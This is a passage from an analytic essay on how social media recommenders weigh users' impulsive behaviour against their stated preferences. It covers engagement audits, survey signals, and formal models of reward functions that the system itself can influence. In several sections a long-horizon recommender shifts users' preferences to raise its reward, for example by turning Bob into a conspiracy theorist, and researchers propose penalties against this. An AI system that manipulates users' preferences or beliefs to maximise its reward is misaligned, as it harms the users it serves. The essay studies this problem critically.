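A company can look for signs of which situation it is in. It could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but so tempting that people stay too long. The company could also suggest a break and see whether people leave at once, which would mean that impulse had been keeping them there. It could count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign. Surveys produce far too little data to choose every post, but a company can use them to judge how far to trust its behavioural data.

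The model is theoretical and doesn't show that any real feed works this way. It also makes the strong assumption that users know how much a visit will be worth to them on average, and that they stay away once that value falls below zero. Someone who overestimates the value of the next visit, or who opens the app out of habit, would keep returning well past the point at which the user in the table quits. In that case, even retention would be poor evidence that people are getting anything from the feed.

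### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

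The audit used chronological tweets as a baseline because they already reflect people's deliberate choice of whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this could have been because people choose to follow emotional accounts. In the audit, any difference between the two sets of tweets comes from the algorithm's selection.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological tweets, in standard deviations |
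|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

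Readers said they liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall than the latest tweets from their contacts, a small gain for a system that tries to predict each person's reactions. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses, so their behaviour favoured the algorithm more clearly than their answers did.

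This fits the potato-chip model, but there are other possible explanations. Participants may have said they disliked angry political tweets because that seemed more respectable. They also had to read and rate about twenty tweets in a row, many of which they would normally have scrolled past. They were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit captured only a single moment. The findings on anger and hostility are firmer than the explanation for them, since Milli and colleagues got similar results when GPT-4, a language model, judged the text of the tweets in place of readers.

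### Why asking people removed only some of the hostility

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that gave people what they said they wanted. For each person, they scored a tweet 1 if the person said they wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they said they didn't, and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter's algorithm had chosen.

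Nearly all of the reduction in hostility, however, came from tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Suppose, for example, that a Democrat's twenty tweets include two in which Republicans insult Democrats and one in which a Democrat insults Republicans. She says she doesn't want the first two but does want the third. A feed built from her answers has one hostile tweet instead of three, and that one attacks her opponents. It also has fewer tweets by Republicans. In the audit, the simulated feed did not clearly improve readers' feelings about the other side compared with the algorithm's feed.

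Research on Facebook had suggested the opposite. As Milli and colleagues describe it, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Agan and colleagues attribute this to how fast people scroll. People's quick, automatic reactions favour others like themselves, and an algorithm that learns from those reactions repeats the bias.

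The two findings are compatible if people reject some of their own biases and endorse others. Someone who notices that she clicks mostly on faces of her own race may be embarrassed and correct for it when asked. Many partisans aren't embarrassed to prefer their own party, so they still prefer it when they stop to think. Asking people would then remove only the biases they reject. This is an interpretation of two studies that used different platforms and methods, and nobody has tested it directly in one experiment.

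The audit's simulated feed also could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. Because the scores had only three possible values, many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues first broke the ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweet instead, hostility fell greatly and people did not see more of their own side. That rule works well, but it comes from the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, not from the readers' answers.

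### The answer depends on the question

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured both kinds of preference in the same people. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they normally would. Then they saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with them more. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy theory post had brought many more unwanted ones.

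The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who did not have it and analysed only 20 participants. In the more informative second half, each participant chose one of three imaginary people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged an ideal news feed for that person. These feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as a feed sorted by engagement did. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, selecting tweets by people's own answers had reduced the number from the other side.

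The results may differ because participants answered different questions. People in the audit said what they themselves wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues asked people to design a good feed for somebody else from posts that already included both sides. A person can sincerely want to avoid her opponents' tweets and also believe that a good feed should include them. Both are stated preferences, so a designer who promises to follow what people say still has to choose which question to ask.

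Companies know how much the wording of a survey question matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that people give different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, it is hard to get anyone to choose less than a four. Companies can also pick a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that users have rated badly is easier to defend than demoting posts the company considers false, even if the same posts end up lower in the feed.

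### Ranking by something other than engagement

To rank by stated preference, a company asks a small random sample of users about posts and predicts how everyone else would answer. A small minority of users produces most likes and comments, so a random sample better represents the rest. But the predictions are poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in answers.

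Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. But companies that attend a workshop on the subject are probably keener on it than most, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive".

Leaked documents give some idea of what these signals can do. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added people's predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Quality scores, another kind of signal, rate a post the same way for everybody, for instance as clickbait or spam, without asking the user. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then risen. Facebook removed several quality scores from the feeds of a random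 group of users. After a month these people were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

So a test that lasts a week or two may favour content that eventually drives people away. These results are convenient for companies, because they suggest that better content pays for itself. But the evidence comes mostly from platforms' own accounts and from documents that somebody chose to leak. Cunningham and colleagues say they know of no clear public evidence that using surveys about individual posts improves retention, although several platforms told them it did.

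In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked tens of thousands of users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just been shown. Adding the answer to a model that predicts whether someone will come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. The researchers then used predicted answers to rank posts higher or lower in a live video feed for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reported content fell by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

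In the same study, researchers asked other people whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. Neither answer improved the prediction of who would return the next day. Meta's question therefore seems to measure something different from how much people value what they have watched. People answer it with a forecast, and someone can correctly predict that she will come back for more of the videos she regrets. Bakhshi and colleagues make no claim about wellbeing and acknowledge that two weeks can't establish lasting value to users. The fall in complaints is a good sign, but an algorithm that uses this survey question is still maximising return to the platform.

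### What it costs a user to steer her feed

Perhaps users can solve the problem themselves by ignoring what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In the model, system 2 decides whether to start on an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also like a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer for longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time will play more of those songs.

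Suppose she listens for 10 minutes on average when she starts on the singer's music and 4 minutes when she starts on calm music, which she never refuses. If she accepts the singer at least 40% of the time, the algorithm does at least as well by recommending the singer, because 40% of 10 minutes is 4 minutes. To change the recommendations, she has to refuse more than 60% of the time. Each time she refuses, she misses some music that she would have enjoyed a little. She also has to distinguish herself from listeners who do want the singer, because the algorithm starts from what people in general do.

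This sacrifice benefits the user only later, so it makes sense only if she plans far enough ahead. Shirali calls the necessary planning horizon the "burden of alignment" and proves that each type of user has a threshold. People who look further ahead than the threshold can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up adapting to it. The threshold can be high, but even a small optional effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else for the user, can lower it a lot. The algorithm can infer from the click that she isn't interested, so she doesn't have to give up as much music to show it.

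Shirali's result is mathematical, but a Facebook analysis from 2022 suggests that such clicks carry a lot of information. People used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook trained a model on signals like the small X that hides a post, and used it in ranking, people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. However, few people use these buttons, and some use them strategically, for example by reporting tweets they disagree with to hide them from others.

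A different approach is to infer why people do things. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to connect many small observations of a person's computer use and suggest a motive. Its example is a student who has a chatbot do her homework because she has taken on too much, although she wants to learn the subject. A system that copied her behaviour would do more of her homework, while one that inferred her motive might protect time for studying. Raters judged these inferences much deeper than those of an earlier method, but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). The researchers tested a personal assistant built this way on only 12 people, and did not test a feed. An inferred motive is also harder to check than a click or an answer, particularly when the person hadn't thought of it.

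### Does reflection reveal the true preference?

Most of this work assumes that when impulse and reflection conflict, reflection is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. This premise has a large effect on their result. In the example with p = 0.8, the user sees four items after system 2 has lost interest, and each counts as a loss of 1 in the model. If the impulsive pleasure of each of those items were also worth 1 to her, it would cancel the losses and the session would be worth 5 instead of 1.

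In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied a similar premise to public policy. They argued that governments and companies should arrange choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria might put fruit before cake while leaving everyone free to take the cake. By this criterion, a recommender's feed is better if its users would judge it to be better. This sounds like a way to improve people's lives without imposing anyone else's values on them.

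But a person can judge the same evening differently at midnight and at breakfast. Economists have often responded by trying to infer what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists. Suppose someone chooses between fruit and cake by taking whichever is displayed first. She may know everything relevant about both and have made no error of logic. In that case, correcting her reasoning would not make her choice depend any less on the display, because there is no hidden preference to recover.

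On Instagram, for example, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default, according to an internal Meta document from 2021 that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some of the 35% may not have noticed the setting, but if the behaviour reveals a preference at all, that preference changes with the default.

One reply is that we can recognise a mistake without assuming a complete inner agent. Someone who clicks on a headline about her town and finds an advertisement didn't get what she was looking for, and a designer can correct for this without a theory of what she would want if she were perfectly rational. Clickbait is therefore an easy case. A comedy clip that she enjoyed and later regretted watching is much harder, because she got what she clicked on.

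Sunstein replies in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018) that the criterion often gives a clear answer. Many people know in advance what they want, like a driver who asks for directions. Many others say they have trouble with self-control and would like to overcome it. Sugden doubts that this second group is as large as it looks, because people can regret a habit without wanting anyone to steer them away from it. For example, someone might wish she watched fewer videos at night and still resent an app that decided for her.

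The objection weakens the idea of a true preference more than it weakens the practice of asking people what they want. If a user says before, during and after a session that she wants fewer celebrity videos, her answers are good evidence even if she has no rational inner self. If her answers change, a designer who treats the calmest one as her real preference is making a choice and should have a reason for it. Even when calm, people can endorse something ugly, as the Twitter users did when they kept the tweets that insulted their opponents.

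Sunstein accepts that the criterion fails in some cases. Sometimes people would be content with any of several outcomes, and sometimes their later approval is a product of how they were steered. A user who comes to love political videos after a year of recommendations may sincerely say that her feed has improved, and so might a user whose feed had led her to gardening.

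## Judging preferences that the system itself has changed

The user who came to love political videos after a year of recommendations may be right that her feed has improved. But her approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feed helped create the taste she now uses to judge it. A company that counted such approval as success could also succeed by changing people's tastes to suit whatever was easiest to supply.

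Many preference shifts are welcome. Plenty of people have found a favourite band or hobby through a recommendation, and few would want a feed that kept their tastes as they were at fifteen. The hard cases are changes that a person would have called bad beforehand but calls good afterwards.

A recommender can change users' tastes without anybody intending it. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a mathematical model in which the algorithm treats users' tastes as fixed while those tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The algorithm must split its recommendations between items it predicts users will like and items it tries out to learn more. If it recommends too many of the predicted favourites, it can polarise users' preferences. Under some conditions it still learns accurately what users want, so good predictions don't prove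 that a system has left their tastes unchanged. But the drift is built into the model, so the analysis can't show how strong it is in a real feed.

### A person whose reward function can change

Engineers often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, normally stays the same.

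*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change. The model includes her "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another. The same video can therefore be worth 5 to her before a change and −5 after it.

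For any one θ, the best policy is the one with the highest total reward when that θ's reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best by all of them, the change in her preferences doesn't affect what the system should do.

In their main example, a system chooses at regular intervals, say daily, whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and a day without them returns him to his original views.

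| | Value to original Bob | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| A day without conspiracy content | 10 | −100 |
| A day with conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob and the conspiracy theorist he could become each evaluate every day, including days when Bob has the other's preferences. Over three days, original Bob scores a feed without conspiracies at 30 and a feed full of them at −300. The conspiracy theorist scores the first at −300 and the second at 300. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

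One apparently sensible response is to judge each day by the preferences Bob has on that day. The first day of conspiracy content then counts as −100, because Bob still has his original preferences. Every later day counts as +100, because by then he likes the content.

| Days counted | Total if the system never shows conspiracies | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
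| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

A system's horizon is the number of steps it counts. Over H days, the feed with conspiracy content scores 100(H − 1) − 100 and the feed without it scores 10H, so changing Bob gives the higher score once H reaches 3. The values for days without conspiracy content come from another example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. If such a day were worth 0 to original Bob instead of 10, the two feeds would tie at H = 2, and changing him would still give the higher score from H = 3.

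A stronger objection from Bob only delays the result. If the first day's penalty were 10,000 instead of 100, changing him would still give a higher total reward by day 113, because the penalty applies only once while the gain recurs daily. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

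If the numbers are right, Bob gains more later than he loses at first, so a hedonist who reads them as pleasure should approve of this outcome. But this assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs and that both report honestly. If original Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could exaggerate his objection until it outweighed the later gains, and the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate in reply.

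The same arithmetic can go against a user's preference even when that preference never changes. Suppose a feed can make a user so excitable that she scores everything 20 points higher. When calm, she gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being worked up. When excited, she gives them 25 and 20, so she prefers being left alone in both moods. If she starts calm, leaving her alone for three steps scores 15, while working her up for two steps and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

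### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, one of which judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. They test the objectives on several examples, including one adapted from Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it might not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. A system could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

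| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to original Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each step, the person as he is then | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Stays as he is |
| Final | The person at the end, for every step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Becomes a poet |
| Initial | The person at the start, for every step | Stays as he is | Becomes a poet |
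| Natural-shift | The person he would have been without the system | Stays as he is | Becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Stays as he is | Stays as he is |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Stays as he is | Becomes a poet |
| Privileged | One version of him, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
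| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | Every version he could become, each with a veto | Stays as he is | Stays as he is |

The final objective assumes that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives a system even more freedom to change them. In Bob's case, a single step is enough. If the system shows him conspiracies, he changes and rates that step 100, while the original Bob would have rated a day without them only 10.

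Letting the initial Bob judge everything protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences keeps him one. If he later changed his mind, the system would try to win him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every month may not help, because he would repeat the views the system had maintained.

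Derek initially prefers to become a poet, but becoming one makes him hate poetry. The system would keep him writing anyway, at a loss of 10 points per step by his own current judgement. Parfit had earlier asked the underlying question about himself. As a young man he wanted to be a poet, even if he later lost the desire, and he asked whether that desire gave him any reason to write poems once he had lost it. Most people would say no, and if they are right, a company shouldn't assume that an old preference still binds someone who has sincerely given it up.

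The natural-shift objective uses the preferences Bob would have developed on his own, so it doesn't freeze his opinions. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the system still pushes him. The objective also can't count a change as an improvement if it would never have happened naturally. For example, if a woman would have been afraid of water all her life without swimming lessons, the lessons are judged by the preferences she would have had while still afraid.

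The constrained objective goes further and forbids any departure from natural development, which would rule out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. In most of the paper's examples, it permits no policy except doing nothing.

With a privileged objective, the designer picks one version of the person as the right judge, such as Bob before the conspiracy theories. This works if the designer chooses well. Some philosophers would choose an ideal version of the person who is calm, impartial and fully informed, but that version is hypothetical, so a company can't ask him what he prefers.

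Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to allow influence that no version of the person could object to. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. From these policies, the system picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy among them is better by one reward function and at least as good by the others. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

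The possible versions of a user rarely all agree, and a rule that requires them to agree gives each one a veto, including versions that never come to exist. Suppose Bob's app could offer him accurate fact-checks, which he would like. If the app could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate them, the rule forbids the app from offering them, even though that version of Bob would exist only if the app created him.

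Only a well-chosen privileged judge and the two most cautious objectives leave both men alone. Under those two objectives the system does nothing, which isn't possible for a feed because it has to put some item first.

### Giving every self some weight

A compromise would be to weigh the preferences of several versions of a person without giving any version a veto. Richard Pettigrew proposes something like this for human decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where a person decides using a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

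The result depends heavily on the weights. A crude version counts both Bobs whatever happens, giving original Bob weight w and the conspiracy theorist weight 1 − w. Over three days, a feed without conspiracies scores 30w − 300(1 − w), and a feed full of them scores −300w + 300(1 − w). The first score is higher only if w is above about 0.65, so with equal weights the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

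Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's theory as progress, but they raise two difficulties. If a person sets new weights at every decision, her plans can become inconsistent. Her present values may already include how much she cares about the person she could become, in which case a separate weight counts that concern twice. When original Bob says he would hate to be a happy conspiracy theorist, he has already taken into account that he would be happy.

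Another of the paper's examples shows a further problem that no formula can solve. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. A training app can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the app to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with the exerciser in place of the conspiracy theorist. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of changing Bob, but a rule based only on the rewards and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike.

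A fair objection is that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the cases, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is part of the explanation, but they doubt that anyone could write down every such fact for a system that handles millions of people and topics. They seem right about a whole social media feed, but a company can still add the most important facts, such as whether a video is accurate.

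### Why a shorter horizon doesn't solve it

If changing Bob's preferences increases the system's reward only from the third day, a company could try to prevent this by building a system that looks only one day ahead. A short horizon does remove some kinds of influence. A system that counts reward over only five steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has no incentive to give up reward now for a later gain that it doesn't count.

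But some influence brings an immediate reward. Suppose a clickbait headline is worth 3 to a user the first time and an honest one is worth 2. After the clickbait she trusts the feed less, and everything in it is worth 1. Over five visits, the honest feed is worth 10 and the clickbait feed is worth 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. A system that looks only one visit ahead chooses clickbait, because 3 is more than 2. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons, according to Carroll and colleagues. They warn that a longer horizon might allow a recommender to learn to build addictive habits, which take time to form and bring their reward later.

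It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises, because one that chooses a single item at a time can still favour long-term results. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last, without planning a sequence. The length of a session depends on later recommendations, so if the company keeps retraining the model on sessions that its own recommendations produced, each round lengthens whole sessions more than the last. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, this retraining converges on the same policy as explicit long-term planning. Real predictions are noisy and users keep changing, so nobody knows how closely deployed systems approach that policy.

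A short horizon also doesn't help people whose preferences have already shifted. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the choice that pleases him today is another conspiracy video.

### Looking for a natural baseline

An earlier proposal keeps the long horizon but penalises the system for shifting users' preferences in ways not considered safe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a company should predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The company would train a model on users' past choices, use it to infer their preferences, and simulate how those preferences would develop under the new system. It would then compare the simulated changes with changes it considers safe.

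One proposed recommender scores each item by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones she started with, and the ones she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random. The third set is a stand-in for how her preferences would have changed naturally. Suppose one video scores 8, 2 and 3, and another scores 6, 5 and 5. The user currently prefers the first, but the recommender ranks the second higher because its scores add up to 16 rather than 13.

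One test of this used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users became more predictable when their preferences were in certain parts of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to push their preferences there.

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
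| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system produced the most engagement by serving things that the original users would have considered worthless. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the recommender that looks one step ahead, which is closer to what most platforms use.

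A system trained on three measures can be expected to do well on them. The more promising result is that the proposal still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on users simulated by their learned model, without access to the true rules for how preferences changed. But they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much unwanted preference change recommenders cause in practice.

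The random feed is the weakest part of the proposal. The paper's ideal baseline is a person who can see everything available and has full control over how her tastes develop. No such person exists, and a random feed approximates her poorly. It would bury the few things a user cares about under thousands that she doesn't, and a year of random videos would also change her tastes.

Other researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, with other recommenders and with no platform at all, and these comparisons can give different answers. A chronological feed depends on which accounts the user followed, often because the platform suggested them. People who leave a platform may still use other recommenders. In a study Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran with Meta before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps. For someone who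 has used ranked feeds since childhood, there may be no fact about what she would naturally want, or none that anyone could discover.

Even a perfect baseline, meaning an estimate of how someone's preferences would have developed without the feed, would measure only how far the feed had moved them, not whether the change was harmful. Without the feed, a user might still have become a conspiracy theorist through his brother-in-law, so the baseline itself can be bad. A baseline is useful for finding large shifts that deserve a closer look, but a system that penalises every departure from it will also penalise a recommendation that led someone to gardening.

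### Preferences about preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes this objection and proposes asking people which changes to their preferences they want. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and be unhappy about that dislike. Meta-preferences can also be about the future. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to start liking them. A feed that gradually led him to like them by showing him recipes would change his preferences as he wanted, while one that always hid mushrooms from him would keep him stuck with his dislike.

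People also care how their preferences change. A man may be happy for a documentary to change his mind about farming, but not for a company to do it by repeating a slogan until it sounds true. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn about violence. It could also tell a user what it has inferred, for instance that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her say whether that should affect her recommendations.

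Warnings about preference changes would require the system to predict how each item will affect each person. A single video usually has very little effect, and users would find a question before every video too disruptive. It seems more practical to ask them occasionally about a longer-term change, such as whether they are glad that their feed has become more political.

The deeper problem is that a feed can also shape the preferences people use to judge their other preferences. If it can give someone a taste for political videos, it can also make her want to be a person who watches them. Asking whether she approves of that wish doesn't solve the problem, because a feed could have shaped her answer too. Ashton and Franklin accept that there is no limit to the number of levels, and that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with apparent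 permission.

In practice the regress may not go very far. A new fast-food restaurant can change what a woman wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. For this sort of reason, Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are generally more stable than preferences, though they leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. The economist David George made the related argument in 2001 that people can still judge a change in their tastes as long as their second-order preferences don't change too.

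A company can also check when a user stated a preference. If she said in January that she didn't want more political content, the recommendations she received from February onwards can't have produced that wish. Her answer is therefore good evidence against a feed that made her more political over the spring. But she may have had good reasons to change her mind, such as an election in her town, and a company that always followed the January answer would again be locking her in. If the old and new answers conflict, the company should at least show her both.

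Asking people in advance is also less useful for experiences that they can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives the example of having a first child. She argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by comparing how much they would value each outcome. Few videos change people this much, but a teenager who is about to spend two years in an online religious community may be unable to give informed consent to how it will change them.

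### Education and manipulation

Paul and Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that this test fails when the nudge has manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues present their concept of an unambiguously desirable policy as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test.

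Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out Bob's conversion, but also a good deal of education. A thirteen-year-old who objects to reading poetry may be grateful at thirty that a teacher made him read it. The requirement can also be met by a bad process, because people can approve both times of something that deceives them. A woman who wants to learn about nutrition may welcome a year of videos on the subject and be delighted with them afterwards, without realising that they were advertisements for supplements.

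The way a preference changed has to count along with the result. Ashton and Franklin describe self-development as a voluntary change through knowledge or experience, and manipulation as a change that someone else makes deliberately and without permission. They add that manipulation need not be secret, because people can know how a trick works and still fall for it. But schoolteachers deliberately change children who never gave permission, and a recommender may change people as a side effect that nobody intended. Neither intention nor permission alone is therefore enough to distinguish self-development from manipulation.

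It may be more useful to ask whether the new preference would survive the person learning more. If someone took up gardening because she watched a video, grew some tomatoes and enjoyed it, learning how the algorithm works would probably not put her off. If she came to despise a politician because of clips that cut his sentences in half, seeing the full speeches might change her mind. An educator can let people check what they were taught without undermining the teaching. But partisans may ignore the full speeches, so keeping the same opinion after seeing them proves little.

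Some preferences shift without any persuasion. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person choosing to change them. The title refers to a fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If a feed drops long articles because they get few clicks, readers may stop missing them, and their contentment then looks like evidence that the company was right to drop them. One test is to bring some long articles back for a while and see whether readers' interest returns.

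Adapting isn't always a mistake. A man of forty who no longer wants to play professional football has adjusted to the facts, and he is probably happier for it. The reader's case is different because the company removed the articles and could restore them.

A company can investigate much of this from its own records, without deciding which version of a user is the real one. It can check whether a video was accurate, whether the feed also showed the user opposing views, and whether she searched for a subject or came across it only through recommendations. Facts like these also help to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana installed the training app to get herself to exercise and can switch off the nudges, she has agreed to the process, even if she resents it at the time. If the app came with her phone and she can't remove it, her case looks much more like Bob's, however fit she becomes.

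## Deciding whose standard governs

People who install a training app to make themselves exercise have chosen the standard by which it nudges them, but hardly anyone has chosen the standard by which Facebook or TikTok ranks their feed. Even if that standard correctly identified what makes a feed better, the company might not be entitled to apply it to people who never agreed to it.

Suppose a company's researchers discover that people's lives go better with less celebrity gossip, and the company quietly removes most of it. Users can't see the new standard or challenge it. On another platform, users debate the same question openly, vote to keep the gossip, and end up slightly worse off. Although the company has the better standard, only the users' decision is legitimate, because the choice was theirs to make.

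### Why being right isn't enough

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, one theory of wellbeing may be true, and a realist could conclude that a company should find it and build it into the feed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) rejects this plan for AI systems in general. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks it very unlikely that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. But his more important argument applies even if one does. The political philosopher John Rawls pointed out that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Someone who had the correct theory would therefore probably be unable to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and would have to impose it on those who still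 disagreed. Gabriel warns that imposing it with a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

A realist might answer that we rightly impose some moral views on people who reject them, such as the view that slavery is wrong. But Rawls was concerned with disagreements between reasonable people, and many disagreements about feeds are like that. For example, one person wants to keep up with news about a war while another wants to forget it for an hour. A realist can also accept that people's right to a say is a moral fact. Similarly, most people who think a doctor knows which operation is best for a patient also think the doctor needs the patient's consent.

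People who don't believe in moral facts face the same question. As Gabriel notes, a company can only build in beliefs about value, so it has to choose whose beliefs to use whether or not any of them are true. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. This approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, so it is not neutral between all moral views. Someone who thinks religious authorities should decide what others watch won't share that conviction.

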